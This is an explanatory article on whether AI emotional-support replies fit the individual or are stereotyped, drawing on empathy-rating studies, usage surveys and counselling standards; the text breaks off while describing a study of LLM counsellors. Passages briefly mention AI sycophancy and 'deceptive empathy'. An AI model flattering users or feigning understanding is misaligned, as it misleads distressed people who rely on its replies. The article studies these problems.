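# Individualized versus stereotyped responses in AI emotional support

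## What it means for support to fit the person

AI emotional support is the use of chatbots and similar systems for comfort, encouragement or advice in times of trouble. People bring bereavements, break-ups, lost jobs and family quarrels to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer immediately, at any hour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes several studies in which participants preferred such replies to ones by physicians, therapists and trained crisis responders. But a high rating doesn't show whether a warm, well-written reply was tailored to the person and their life or would suit almost anyone with the same kind of trouble.

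### One reply, two people

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who turn to a chatbot after a failed presentation. One is a perfectionist who fixates on minor flaws, and the other is resilient but frustrated at the lack of constructive feedback. Both receive the reply "Don't be too hard on yourself." Ye and colleagues suggest that the perfectionist might feel the remark belittles their sense of responsibility, while the resilient person might take it as encouragement to accept the setback and grow.

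Suppose both people typed the same sentence: "My presentation went badly today and I can't stop thinking about it." The perfectionist is dwelling on one wrong figure that seems to undo twenty good slides, while the resilient person is wondering why the room went quiet. For the perfectionist, it might help to take the flaw seriously by asking how large it was, who noticed, and whether a short correction would fix it. The resilient person has little self-reproach to soften. The kind words do no harm and may even please this person, but they don't explain what went wrong. A draft message asking a colleague for two honest comments would probably help more.

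An outside reader would find little to fault in the reply. Ye and colleagues note that a language model acting as judge might score it highly for expressing empathy, while the perfectionist might rate it poorly. This example is an illustration rather than data, but they also test models on simulated users, which are language models that play a person in trouble from a written profile.

A support seeker is the person who describes a problem and receives the reply. An individualized response is one whose content would change if the seeker's relevant circumstances changed. A stereotyped response is based on what suits the average person with that problem, or the average member of the seeker's group, regardless of the seeker's own circumstances. Fit is how well a reply suits the seeker's circumstances, needs and aims. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reply seems to the person rating it, who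 may be the seeker or a stranger.

A stereotyped response can fit by luck. If most people who fail at a presentation blame themselves too much, then "Don't be too hard on yourself" suits most of them. An individualized response can also fail to fit, as when a chatbot with a record of someone's perfectionism recommends therapy for it but the person only wanted to fix a slide. Deciding which circumstances are "relevant" under the definition takes a judgement about the trouble itself, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. Advice about a failed presentation need not change because the speaker lives in Leeds rather than Bristol, but it probably should change if the speaker is on probation and the manager was in the room.

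If two people send identical messages and a supporter knows nothing else about them, the replies can differ only by chance. To individualize its support, a system needs more information, either from stored memory of earlier conversations or from asking the person a question. It could ask both people "What part of it keeps coming back to you?" and then give them different advice depending on their answers. A single exchange may therefore be too little to judge a system on.

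People also differ in the kind of support they want. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States about what empathy meant to them. Their answers covered five components (understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping), but each person emphasized some and left out others, and they wanted different forms and levels of empathy. Most thought that a chatbot cannot resonate or care as a human does, but still felt that it understood their context and gave practical help. Twenty-one interviews can't show how common each preference is, and the study recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot. Even so, the interviews make it unlikely that everyone would want the same mix of comfort and advice.

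### Three meanings of "stereotyped"

The complaint that AI replies are stereotyped can refer to a fixed form, to general content or to group assumptions.

Replies have a fixed form when they make the same supportive moves in the same order. Each move, such as validating a feeling or giving advice, is a tactic, and an order of tactics that many replies share is a template. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found one template that matched 83 to 90 percent of AI-written replies, and 60 to 83 percent in a held-out sample.

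General content is advice that would suit anyone with the same problem, such as getting some rest, talking to someone they trust, or remembering that one bad day doesn't define them. Group assumptions are beliefs about age, sex, culture or another category, used in place of knowledge about the individual. A reply based on them might assure a 24-year-old that there is plenty of time to recover, or advise a woman to work on her confidence when she never said she lacked it.

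A reply can be formulaic, general or stereotyped without being the other two. A reply that restates the trouble, validates the feeling and then gives advice follows a template, but its content is specific if the advice is to send the client the corrected figure tonight because the client decides tomorrow. A friend who answers with a joke, a story about their own worst talk and "you'll laugh about this in a year" breaks the template, but the message would suit anybody. "At 58 you have nothing left to prove" is neither formulaic nor general, since it would make no sense to a graduate trainee, but it relies on an assumption about people of 58. Someone that age who is the family's only earner and expects redundancies in the spring may have a lot to prove.

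This complicates measurement. Counting tactics can reveal a fixed form but can't show whether the advice is general. If a researcher changes the age in a message and the advice changes too, the result may look like tailoring when it is only another kind of stereotype. Age, sex and culture can be relevant when they directly affect a person's options. For example, pension rules depend on age, and a migrant's right to stay may depend on keeping a job. Advice becomes stereotyped when it relies on a group label to assume traits, wishes or means that nobody has asked about.

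A reply that repeats a person's details can also easily seem to fit them, even when its advice is generic. For example, an AI might reply, "Presenting the quarterly figures to a new director, two weeks after your father's operation, must have left you feeling exposed. Be kind to yourself, and remember that one presentation doesn't define you." This advice could go to anyone, and it would be the same if the operation were a house move or a divorce. In an individualized response, the advice would depend on the operation. For instance, the director may not know about it, and a brief explanation might change how she judges the presentation. Restating details can comfort the support seeker by showing that the message got through, but it is weak evidence that the rest of the reply depends on the person.

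### How a language model arrives at a supportive reply

A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, given the conversation so far, and the software selects one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict text in an enormous body of human writing, which includes many condolences, pep talks and advice columns. They then train it on sample conversations and on preferences between replies. In a common version of preference training, raters compare two replies to the same message, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

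The Association for Psychological Science reports that Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, compares the outcome to the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of a cow, and their average was very close to the true weight because independent errors cancel out. Thornton argues that a model trained on many people's supportive writing likewise loses the faults of individual replies and produces replies that readers recognize as good.

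This is an argument, not an experiment, and the comparison to guessing a cow's weight is weak on the question of fit. A cow has one weight, so whatever averaging discards is error, but two people with the same trouble may need different replies, and averaging may discard what would have suited one of them. However, a language model doesn't compute one average for everybody. Its probabilities depend on the conversation, and added detail can shift them, so the pull toward a typical reply is probably strongest when the message contains little detail.

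Preference training could add to that pull. A standard formula gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Here x is the message, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The score takes account of the person who wrote the message only as far as x describes them. Say that seven raters in ten resemble the resilient speaker and choose "Don't be too hard on yourself", while three resemble the perfectionist and choose a reply about correcting the slide. The scores that best fit those choices put the first reply ahead by ln(7/3), about 0.85. Adjusting the chatbot toward higher scores then makes that reply more likely for everyone who sends the message, including perfectionists.

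Research on other kinds of writing is consistent with this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that models write less varied text after such training than before it, partly because human raters favor familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), on repetition in AI-written stories, cites work finding that training on sample replies preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, a model's repeated answers all shared one meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Giving the same answer each time is not a serious fault when the question is factual, so this figure should not be applied to replies about grief.

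Reward models can also exaggerate slight patterns in raters' choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of superficial features of replies had a correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with people's preferences.

None of these three works examined emotional support. Training on many people's text and on raters' preferences plausibly steers supportive replies toward what most people like, but this is still a hypothesis. To test it directly, researchers could take the same model before and after preference training, give both versions the same problem in the lives of several different people, and compare how much each version's advice changes from person to person.

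### How many people use AI for emotional support

Estimates of how many adults use AI for emotional support range from a tenth to a third, largely because surveys count different things. The narrowest count is from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so that is roughly one chatbot user in five. Use falls sharply with age, from 20 percent of those aged 18 to 29 to 13 percent at 30 to 49, 4 percent at 50 to 64 and 2 percent at 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

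The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27 percent of US adults who use the internet use AI companions. However, it counts a much wider range of uses, including entertainment, relationship advice, romantic conversation and connection when alone (*Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*).

British figures are similar. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that 33 percent of a census-representative sample of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, which included companionship and social interaction as well as support. Only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily, so most of the 33 percent were occasional users. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports 31 percent, but that is a share of regular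 language model users rather than all adults, and it includes people who ask for help with decisions.

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who use generative AI, found that 29.3 percent had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice. The share was 47.0 percent among those in severe distress, and distress predicted such use better than attachment style did. If that pattern holds generally, people who seek emotional support from AI tend to be more distressed than the average user, and a reply that suits the average user may suit them less well.

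There are three views on what support seekers need from a reply. The first is that good general support is enough, because distress has much in common from one life to the next and a person who feels heard already has most of what a written reply can give. The second, from counselling, is that support must fit the person, because the same trouble can have different causes and call for different help. The third is that tailoring has its own risks, since it requires private details, can lead to assumptions based on a person's group, and can result in sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Choosing between these views depends on how much people with the same trouble differ in what helps them, whether a reader who knows nothing about the support seeker can recognize a poor fit, and whether a model's advice changes when the circumstances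 do. It also depends on how much harm confident general advice can cause in a life transition (a change that reorders a person's life, such as bereavement, divorce or migration) and whether people who receive tailored support end up better off.

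## The view that good general support is enough

People who hold this view accept that lives differ, but think most people want a reply to show that they have been understood, reassure them that their reaction is normal and perhaps suggest a sensible next step. An AI that guesses at what is particular to someone's situation may guess wrong. In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) add that AI can simulate empathy without human biases, and propose that this could improve human welfare, though they acknowledge serious pitfalls. The case for this view draws on ratings of AI replies, research into psychotherapy and prediction, and how little other support many people can get.

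### Ratings of AI and human replies

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes favored AI, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54.

Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine studies that used different rating scales:

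g = J × (mean AI rating − mean human rating) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings, pooled across the two groups, and J corrects for small samples. J is about 0.98 with 20 ratings in each group and approaches 1 as the groups grow. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a g of 0.54 means the average AI reply scores about half a point higher. If both sets of ratings also follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65 percent of the time, which is a clear advantage, though the human reply would still score higher about a third of the time.

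In health care the gap looks larger. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that used messages from real patients. AI replies got significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with suitable figures, not exactly the same 13, gave a standardized difference of 0.87 (on the same scale as g), or a 73 percent chance that the AI reply seems more empathic than the human one. Results ranged widely, from a lead of 2.08 for AI in answering patients' complaints to a lead of 0.99 for human dermatologists.

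Every rater in these studies was an observer rather than the patient who had asked the question, and most studies measured empathy with a single rating question. Only two studies had clinicians answer their own patients with access to the patients' records. AI led by 0.48 in one, on internal medicine, which is well below the average, and the humans led by 0.99 in the other, the dermatology study. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but their results are what one would expect if knowing the patient improved the reply.

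*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies from GPT-4 with replies from volunteers trained to answer crisis calls. The researchers prepared ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. GPT-4 wrote five empathetic responses to each account, and five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto responded to the same accounts. In the third of four experiments, 247 people recruited online read all ten accounts, each with one AI reply and one human reply picked at random. They rated each reply on a five-point scale for how well it reflected the narrator's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was (which counted against it), and then chose the better of the two.

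The AI replies averaged 4.08 for compassion, and the crisis responders' replies averaged 3.47. The gap was wider for bad experiences (0.71) than for good ones (0.51). In the fourth experiment, 58 people also judged how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. The AI replies scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on caring (3.24 against 2.69).

The AI and the volunteers knew nothing about the person beyond a short text and could not ask questions, which ruled out much of what a crisis responder does on the telephone. The experiment is good evidence that AI writes better general support than trained people do under the same limits. However, it did not compare general support with individualized support, and raters who are not the support seeker may not notice when a response fits that person poorly.

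A simpler explanation is that AI replies score higher because they are longer, but length can't be the whole explanation. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, shortened ChatGPT replies did not score significantly higher than replies from surgeons and their staff. But in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, GPT-4 Turbo and human writers with a background in psychology both averaged 234 words, and the AI replies scored 4.18 for empathy while the human replies scored 3.71. Two other models scored about as well as GPT-4 Turbo with much shorter replies.

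Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, come closest to testing support that could suit anybody. They asked AI models, laypeople and licensed mental health professionals how to help someone who had received an abusive message online, such as "You're an idiot." They gave no other information about the target. When 431 people read a sample of the replies, they rated the AI's higher than the professionals' for taking the target's perspective (4.95 against 4.23) and for encouraging action (5.22 against 3.61). The AI replies also left readers feeling more heard and more able to cope.

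This gives some support to the view that general support is enough, because replies written for nobody in particular made readers feel understood. The AI replies also offered 5.6 ways of coping on average, against 1.3 in the human ones, so readers, who know their own circumstances best, could do some of the tailoring themselves by choosing what suited them. But the AI's high scores for perspective-taking are also a little worrying, because it had almost no information about the person's perspective.

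Some evidence also comes from actual support seekers. In the last of four studies in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They later received one reply from each source they had chosen. They rated the AI replies 0.26 points higher both for empathy and for making them feel heard. This difference is much smaller than the roughly 0.8 points in the second study, where participants imagined themselves in invented situations and undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The comparison between human and AI replies in the last study is limited because the human writers were still strangers and people rated AI only on situations they had chosen to give it.

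### When people know the reply came from AI

People tend to rate a reply lower when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written responses to their own emotional situations. Participants who saw the response labelled as human rated it as more empathic and supportive than those who saw it labelled as AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice 0.27 standard deviations higher on empathy when it was labelled as human rather than AI. They rated advice credited to both a human and an AI no higher than advice credited to AI alone.

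Not every study finds that people clearly rate advice lower when it is labeled as AI-written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate relationship advice. AI-written advice scored higher for quality than human-written advice (4.02 against 3.58), and the label made no significant difference by the study's strict threshold. But the same AI texts averaged 4.13 when labeled as human-written and 3.91 when labeled as AI-written, so a small penalty remains plausible.

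Some evidence of bias against AI is weaker than it first appears. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 Swedish clinicians to judge answers to letters in a newspaper advice column without knowing who had written the answers. The clinicians rated the AI's answers as equal to or better than the experts', and could not tell them apart. For emotional empathy, answers they thought an expert had written scored 4.12, while those they thought were AI-written scored 2.42. This could mean that they marked down answers they suspected were AI-written, or that when they liked an answer, they guessed an expert had written it.

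People who use ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI, so ratings of labelled replies are a better guide to everyday use than ratings of unlabelled ones. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' third experiment, the AI's replies were rated 0.83 points higher than crisis responders' replies without labels, but only 0.38 points higher with them. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies also knew the source, and they chose a human 57 to 62 percent of the time even though they rated the AI's replies higher.

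People value the same words less when they are labeled as coming from an AI, which weakens the claim that most of the benefit of support comes from the words themselves. But this doesn't favor tailoring, because a reply that fits the person perfectly would carry the same label and presumably lose value too.

### What different therapies have in common

In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that very different psychotherapies all seemed to succeed, and suggested that they worked because of what they had in common. Psychologists now call these shared elements common factors. They include the therapist's warmth and empathy, the client's expectation of getting better, and the working relationship between client and therapist, known as the alliance. If these matter more than any specific technique, it may be enough for a chatbot to be warm, encouraging and credible, even without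 an expert account of each person's problem.

Bruce Wampold, one of the best-known defenders of common factors theory, collected the evidence in *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?* (2015). He reported effects of 0.63 standard deviations for empathy, 0.57 for the alliance between therapist and client, and 0.24 for expectation. Differences between established therapies were less than 0.20. When researchers removed an ingredient considered essential to a therapy, outcomes worsened by an average of only 0.01.

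Research on empathy also supports this view. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples totaling 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's improvement. Ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed predicted improvement better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. That suggests feeling understood may matter more than being understood correctly, and a good general reply can make someone feel understood.

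However, a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in outcomes. Wampold's comparison is also uneven, because the figures for empathy and alliance come mostly from correlations, while those for removing ingredients from a therapy come from experiments. The correlations may arise partly because clients who are already improving like their therapist more. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The role of common factors in psychotherapy outcomes*, concluded that nobody had yet shown that any factor, common or specific, causes recovery.

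Experiments outside psychotherapy have tested the effect of warmth. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome to a waiting list, sham acupuncture from a businesslike practitioner, or the same sham acupuncture from a warm and confident one. After three weeks, 28, 44 and 62 percent respectively reported adequate relief. Both acupuncture groups received the same sham treatment, so the extra benefit in the third group must have come from the practitioner's manner. But the warm practitioners also asked patients about their symptoms, their lives and what they thought the illness meant, so their warmth was partly a response to the individual.

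The common-factors argument as a whole has the same difficulty, because factors that different therapies share need not be the same for every client. In the standard account by the psychologist Edward Bordin (1979), an alliance consists of an emotional bond and agreement on the goals and tasks of the work. A therapist can't agree on goals with a client without finding out what that client wants. Among Wampold's common factors, goal consensus and collaboration had the largest effect, at 0.72. A chatbot that is kind to everyone in the same way supplies some of what therapies share, but probably not goal consensus and collaboration.

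### When the average beats a guess about the individual

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. A clinician can study the case and form a judgement, or a fixed rule can combine a few facts in the same way every time. For example, a rule might use age and the number of earlier offences to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the rule did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found a similar result across 136 studies. Rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies.

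Clinicians lose partly because they are inconsistent and give too much weight to vivid details. A chatbot that infers a personality from three sentences could make the same mistake. Departing from the average can then add error. Suppose that people who have just lost a job differ in how much of a reply they want to be practical advice rather than comfort, and that the ideal share averages 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A general reply gives everyone 40 percent, so its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. A tailored reply follows the chatbot's guess about each person, and these guesses are right on average but have a standard deviation of 15 points around the person's true ideal.

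| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the group average | 10² = 100 | 10 points |
| Follow the guess about each person | 15² = 225 | 15 points |

The tailored reply does worse even though people differ and the guesses contain information about them. Following a guess helps only if its error is smaller than the variation among people. If people in the same trouble are much alike, or a short message reveals little about them, a reply suited to the average person is safer.

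But the chatbot can do better than either row of the table by starting from the average and moving part of the way toward its guess. If the errors in the guesses are unrelated to people's true ideals, the best fraction to move is 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31. For someone who seems to want 70 percent advice, the reply should contain about 49 percent. This lowers the mean squared error to about 69, below that of both the average and the raw guess. If asking a question shrinks the error of the guess to 5 points, the best fraction rises to 0.8 and the mean squared error falls to 20. The example therefore supports both being cautious with weak evidence and seeking better evidence.

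In Meehl's findings, the rules that predicted better than clinicians were individualized, even though they involved no intuition. They used facts about each person, so a 50-year-old first offender and a 19-year-old repeat offender got different predictions. Giving everyone the same reply is more like predicting the same outcome for every prisoner, which Meehl did not recommend.

Meehl also saw that a single fact can overturn a good rule. For example, a formula may give a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Similarly, if someone writing about a break-up mentions that their former partner still has a key and came in last night, the usual advice to give it time does not address the problem. Meehl and later researchers warned that clinicians tend to see too many of these exceptions, so a supporter should depart from the usual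 advice only when the fact is clear and plainly matters.

Responses designed for the average person also work best when a slightly wrong response helps nearly as much as the right one. That may be the case for the mix of comfort and advice, but not for a decision such as whether to sign a severance agreement on Friday, where half of the people might be right to sign and half right to refuse.

### When the alternative is no support

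For many people, the realistic alternative to a general reply is no reply. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, cite estimates that only 23 percent of people with depression in high-income countries get adequate treatment, and 3 percent in low- and middle-income countries. Bergner and colleagues point out that professional help can also seem excessive for smaller troubles. People who have been harassed may keep quiet because they expect others to judge or dismiss them. A kind and competent message that helps even a little could do a lot of good across millions of conversations.

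Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people in eight countries who had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Many had turned to a chatbot because therapy was too expensive, was unavailable or had not helped. Most said the chatbot had improved their lives. One man described the advice he got as general, such as breathing exercises, meditating and slowing down, but still considered it practical help. However, the participants were mostly frequent users, so they were unlikely to include people who had tried a chatbot once and given up.

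*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) compares AI empathy to a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using it. This objection applies however well the empathy fits the person.

The shortage of care is a strong argument for AI support, but a weaker one for keeping that support general. A chatbot that asks one good question before it gives advice is just as cheap and just as available at two in the morning. Some people will not want to answer questions, and a general reply may serve them better. But in the study by Siddals and colleagues, one participant complained that chatbots "always jump to the solution", and another saw little point in telling a chatbot about each day if it never built up a picture of his life.

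## The counselling view that support must fit the person

Counsellors learn to understand a client's life before they offer solutions. Their professional standards treat understanding the particular client as part of competent work, so a reply that would suit anyone with the same problem does not meet those standards, even if the client likes it.

### Accurate empathy

The classic account is *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change*, in which the American psychologist Carl Rogers (1957) proposed six conditions that would together be enough for a client to change. The client and therapist must be in psychological contact, and the client must have an inner conflict that makes them anxious or vulnerable. The therapist must be genuine, accept the client unconditionally, and understand the client's "internal frame of reference". Finally, the client must notice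 this acceptance and understanding, at least a little.

A client's frame of reference is how things look to them, including what an event means to them. Rogers described empathy as sensing the client's private world as if it were one's own, without forgetting the "as if". A therapist who does this can reflect what the client already knows and also put into words what the client is only dimly aware of. For example, a man whose mother has died after a long illness may feel sad, relieved, and ashamed of being relieved. Telling him that "losing a parent is devastating" acknowledges his sadness, which most bereaved people share, but it may make his shame worse.

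Rogers' last two conditions distinguish between understanding a client and the client feeling understood. A chatbot that makes people feel understood without grasping what the event means to them meets at most the sixth condition. Whether clients lose anything by this is an empirical question, and Rogers offered the conditions as hypotheses to test. Perceived empathy predicts improvement better than tests of accuracy do, which suggests that the loss may sometimes be small.

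He also thought that the same six conditions would work for every client, and that a therapist didn't need an accurate diagnosis first but did need to understand each client as an individual. Under modern professional standards, the choice of help should also vary with the client.

### What the professional codes require

The American Psychological Association's *Policy Statement on Evidence-Based Practice in Psychology* (2005) defines evidence-based practice as having three parts: sound research, the psychologist's expertise, and "patient characteristics, culture, and preferences". Research shows what tends to help people with a given problem. Expertise includes assessing the person, adapting the treatment, and noticing when it isn't working. The third part covers the patient's circumstances, values, and goals.

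The definition includes the third part mainly because similar symptoms can have different causes. Two people may both sleep badly after a divorce, one because of debts and the other because the house is now silent. The same research on insomnia applies to both, but only the first needs a debt adviser. The definition doesn't specify how much weight each part should get when they conflict, and *Evidence-based practice in psychology* describes combining them as complex. The association didn't approve its first comprehensive guidelines on how to combine them until 2021.

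The American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* requires counsellors and clients to draw up counselling plans together and review them regularly. The plans must be "consistent with the abilities, temperament, developmental level, and circumstances of clients". Counsellors must avoid imposing their own values. They should also recognize that support networks mean different things to different clients, and involve other people only when appropriate and with the client's consent. By that standard, a counsellor should find out what a client's family is like before suggesting that the client reach out to them.

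The code's rules on assessment also require counsellors to recognize that culture affects how clients define and experience their problems. Counsellors must be careful with tests whose norms (the reference scores used to interpret a result) come from a population other than the client's. If the norms don't suit the client, the counsellor must say so when reporting the result. A chatbot could similarly tell a support seeker that its advice helps many people in their position but that it doesn't know whether the advice would help them.

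A counsellor who learns that a client comes from a close-knit religious community has reason to ask what the community would think of a divorce, but assuming that the client wants to stay married would be a stereotyped response.

The 2014 edition appears to still be in force in early December 2026. According to the National Board for Certified Counselors' *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), the American Counseling Association planned to put a revised code to its governing board in fall 2026. A notice on the page for the association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) gave the same season for publication and said that a task force was still working through comments. The revision is unlikely to drop the emphasis on the individual, since what appears to be the draft preamble, in the association's *ACA Code of Ethics*, still lists the "uniqueness of people within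 their social and cultural contexts" among the profession's core values.

### A case formulation, step by step

Counsellors often turn what they learn about a client into a case formulation, which is a working account of what causes and maintains this client's difficulty. They use it to choose what to do. Take an invented client, Martin, who is 51 and lost his job as manager of a parcel depot five weeks ago. He tells a counsellor, "I sit down to do applications and I just can't." The counsellor might proceed as follows:

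1. **Describe the problem closely.** She asks where and when it happens. Martin spends nine to five in the public library, in his work clothes, with a form open on the screen. He usually stops at the box for his contact details.
2. **Find out what set it off.** Martin hasn't told his wife. He meant to on the day the depot closed, but her sister was visiting, and the next morning he left the house at the usual time.
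3. **Ask about earlier experience.** He was out of work for eight months in 2009 and remembers his wife crying over the bills.
4. **Work out what keeps the problem going.** An employer might telephone the house. When Martin closes the form his fear of discovery eases, which makes him more likely to close it next time. Meanwhile the secret gets harder to confess.
5. **Look for what could help.** His severance pay will last until February, and a former colleague has offered to recommend him.

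The counsellor now suspects that Martin avoids applications because they could expose his secret. Without that suspicion, she might have told him that losing a job knocks anyone's confidence and suggested one application a day. That is sensible advice for many people, but it would push Martin toward what he fears without addressing the fear. Instead she can say, "It sounds as though every form you finish brings the conversation with your wife closer. Have I got that right?"

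If Martin agrees, she can ask what he thinks his wife would say, and whether he has any reason to be afraid of her. If his wife would be hurt but kind, they could plan what he will say tonight, but the same plan could put him in danger if his wife has been violent before.

The counsellor then checks her formulation against what happens. If Martin tells his wife and still can't finish a form two weeks later, the formulation was wrong or incomplete. The counsellor might then look into depression, which can also stop people from starting things.

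Somebody else could open with the same sentence after sending ninety applications and getting three replies. She has nothing to hide but has concluded that trying is pointless, so she and the counsellor might begin with her CV. Whether treatment built on such formulations works better than standard treatment is a separate question, discussed later with the evidence on tailoring.

### Scoring fit in a recorded session

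Supervisors and researchers use rating scales, such as the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, to judge how well a counsellor responds to the client in a recorded session. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about change. To use the code, a trained coder listens to part of the session, usually 20 minutes, gives overall ratings from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and partnership, and counts particular kinds of remark.

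Two of these remarks are simple and complex reflections. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said and adds little. A complex reflection adds meaning that the client has implied but not stated. The coder works out the share of complex reflections as

share of complex reflections = complex / (simple + complex)

A counsellor with 12 simple and 8 complex reflections scores 40 percent. In the current version of the code, 40 percent is fair and 50 percent is good. These thresholds come from expert opinion rather than evidence about client outcomes.

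Suppose Martin has told the counsellor about his secret and then says, "My wife made my sandwiches this morning, same as always." The table shows three possible replies and how a coder would probably treat them.

| Reply | Probable coding |
|---|---|
| "It's wonderful to have such a supportive partner. Lean on her while you look for something new." | Persuasion, because it gives advice that Martin didn't ask for; low empathy |
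| "She made your lunch, as usual." | Simple reflection |
| "She's packing lunch for a job that's gone, and every time she does, it gets harder to tell her." | Complex reflection; high empathy |

The first reply recommends that Martin lean on the one person he is hiding from. It is the warmest in tone, and someone who saw only his remark might prefer it. The third reply depends on what he said earlier and would make no sense to a man whose wife knew.

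The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale serves a similar purpose for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, and several assess how well the therapist's work fits the patient. On the item for understanding, a therapist who can rephrase what the patient says explicitly but repeatedly misses subtler signals scores about 2, while one who thoroughly understands the patient's point of view scores 6. The homework item distinguishes general from individual advice more directly. Assigning standard exercises relevant to the session scores 4, and a 6 requires homework designed for the patient.

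For Martin, a standard exercise might be a diary of negative thoughts about job hunting. A tailored one might be to write down what he expects his wife to say, tell her, and then compare her response with his prediction. The diary scores respectably on the scale, which rates good general help as competent and individual help as better.

Both instruments are limited as measures of fit. Coders hear the session but usually know nothing else about the client, so they can't detect a mismatch with something the client never mentioned. A high share of complex reflections doesn't show that the counsellor's guesses were right. High scores may not predict recovery well either. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) pooled studies of psychotherapy and found a correlation of only 0.07 between therapists' rated competence and patients' outcomes, which was not significantly different from zero.

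This finding is a problem for the counselling view, since these scales describe what the profession itself considers good work. Many of the studies were clinical trials, which may partly explain the result. Therapists in trials receive training and supervision, so they differ little from one another, and a scale can't predict much from small differences. Even so, a reply's score on such a scale is weak evidence that it will help.

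### Applying the standards to AI counsellors

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, compared the behaviour of language models with professional codes, mainly that of the American Psychological Association. The researchers worked with seven peer counsellors, laypeople trained in CBT techniques who volunteer on an online support platform. From May 2023 to October 2024, the counsellors wrote and revised prompts instructing models to run a CBT session. They tested the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions with versions of GPT, Llama and Claude, and discussed the results in weekly meetings. The researchers observed and analysed 60 of these discussions.

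Three licensed psychologists then assessed 27 simulated sessions. To create these, the researchers gave a model public transcripts of real sessions with human peer counsellors, up to a client's message, and had it write the next reply. From both sources they identified 15 kinds of ethical violation in five groups: lack of contextual adaptation, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises.

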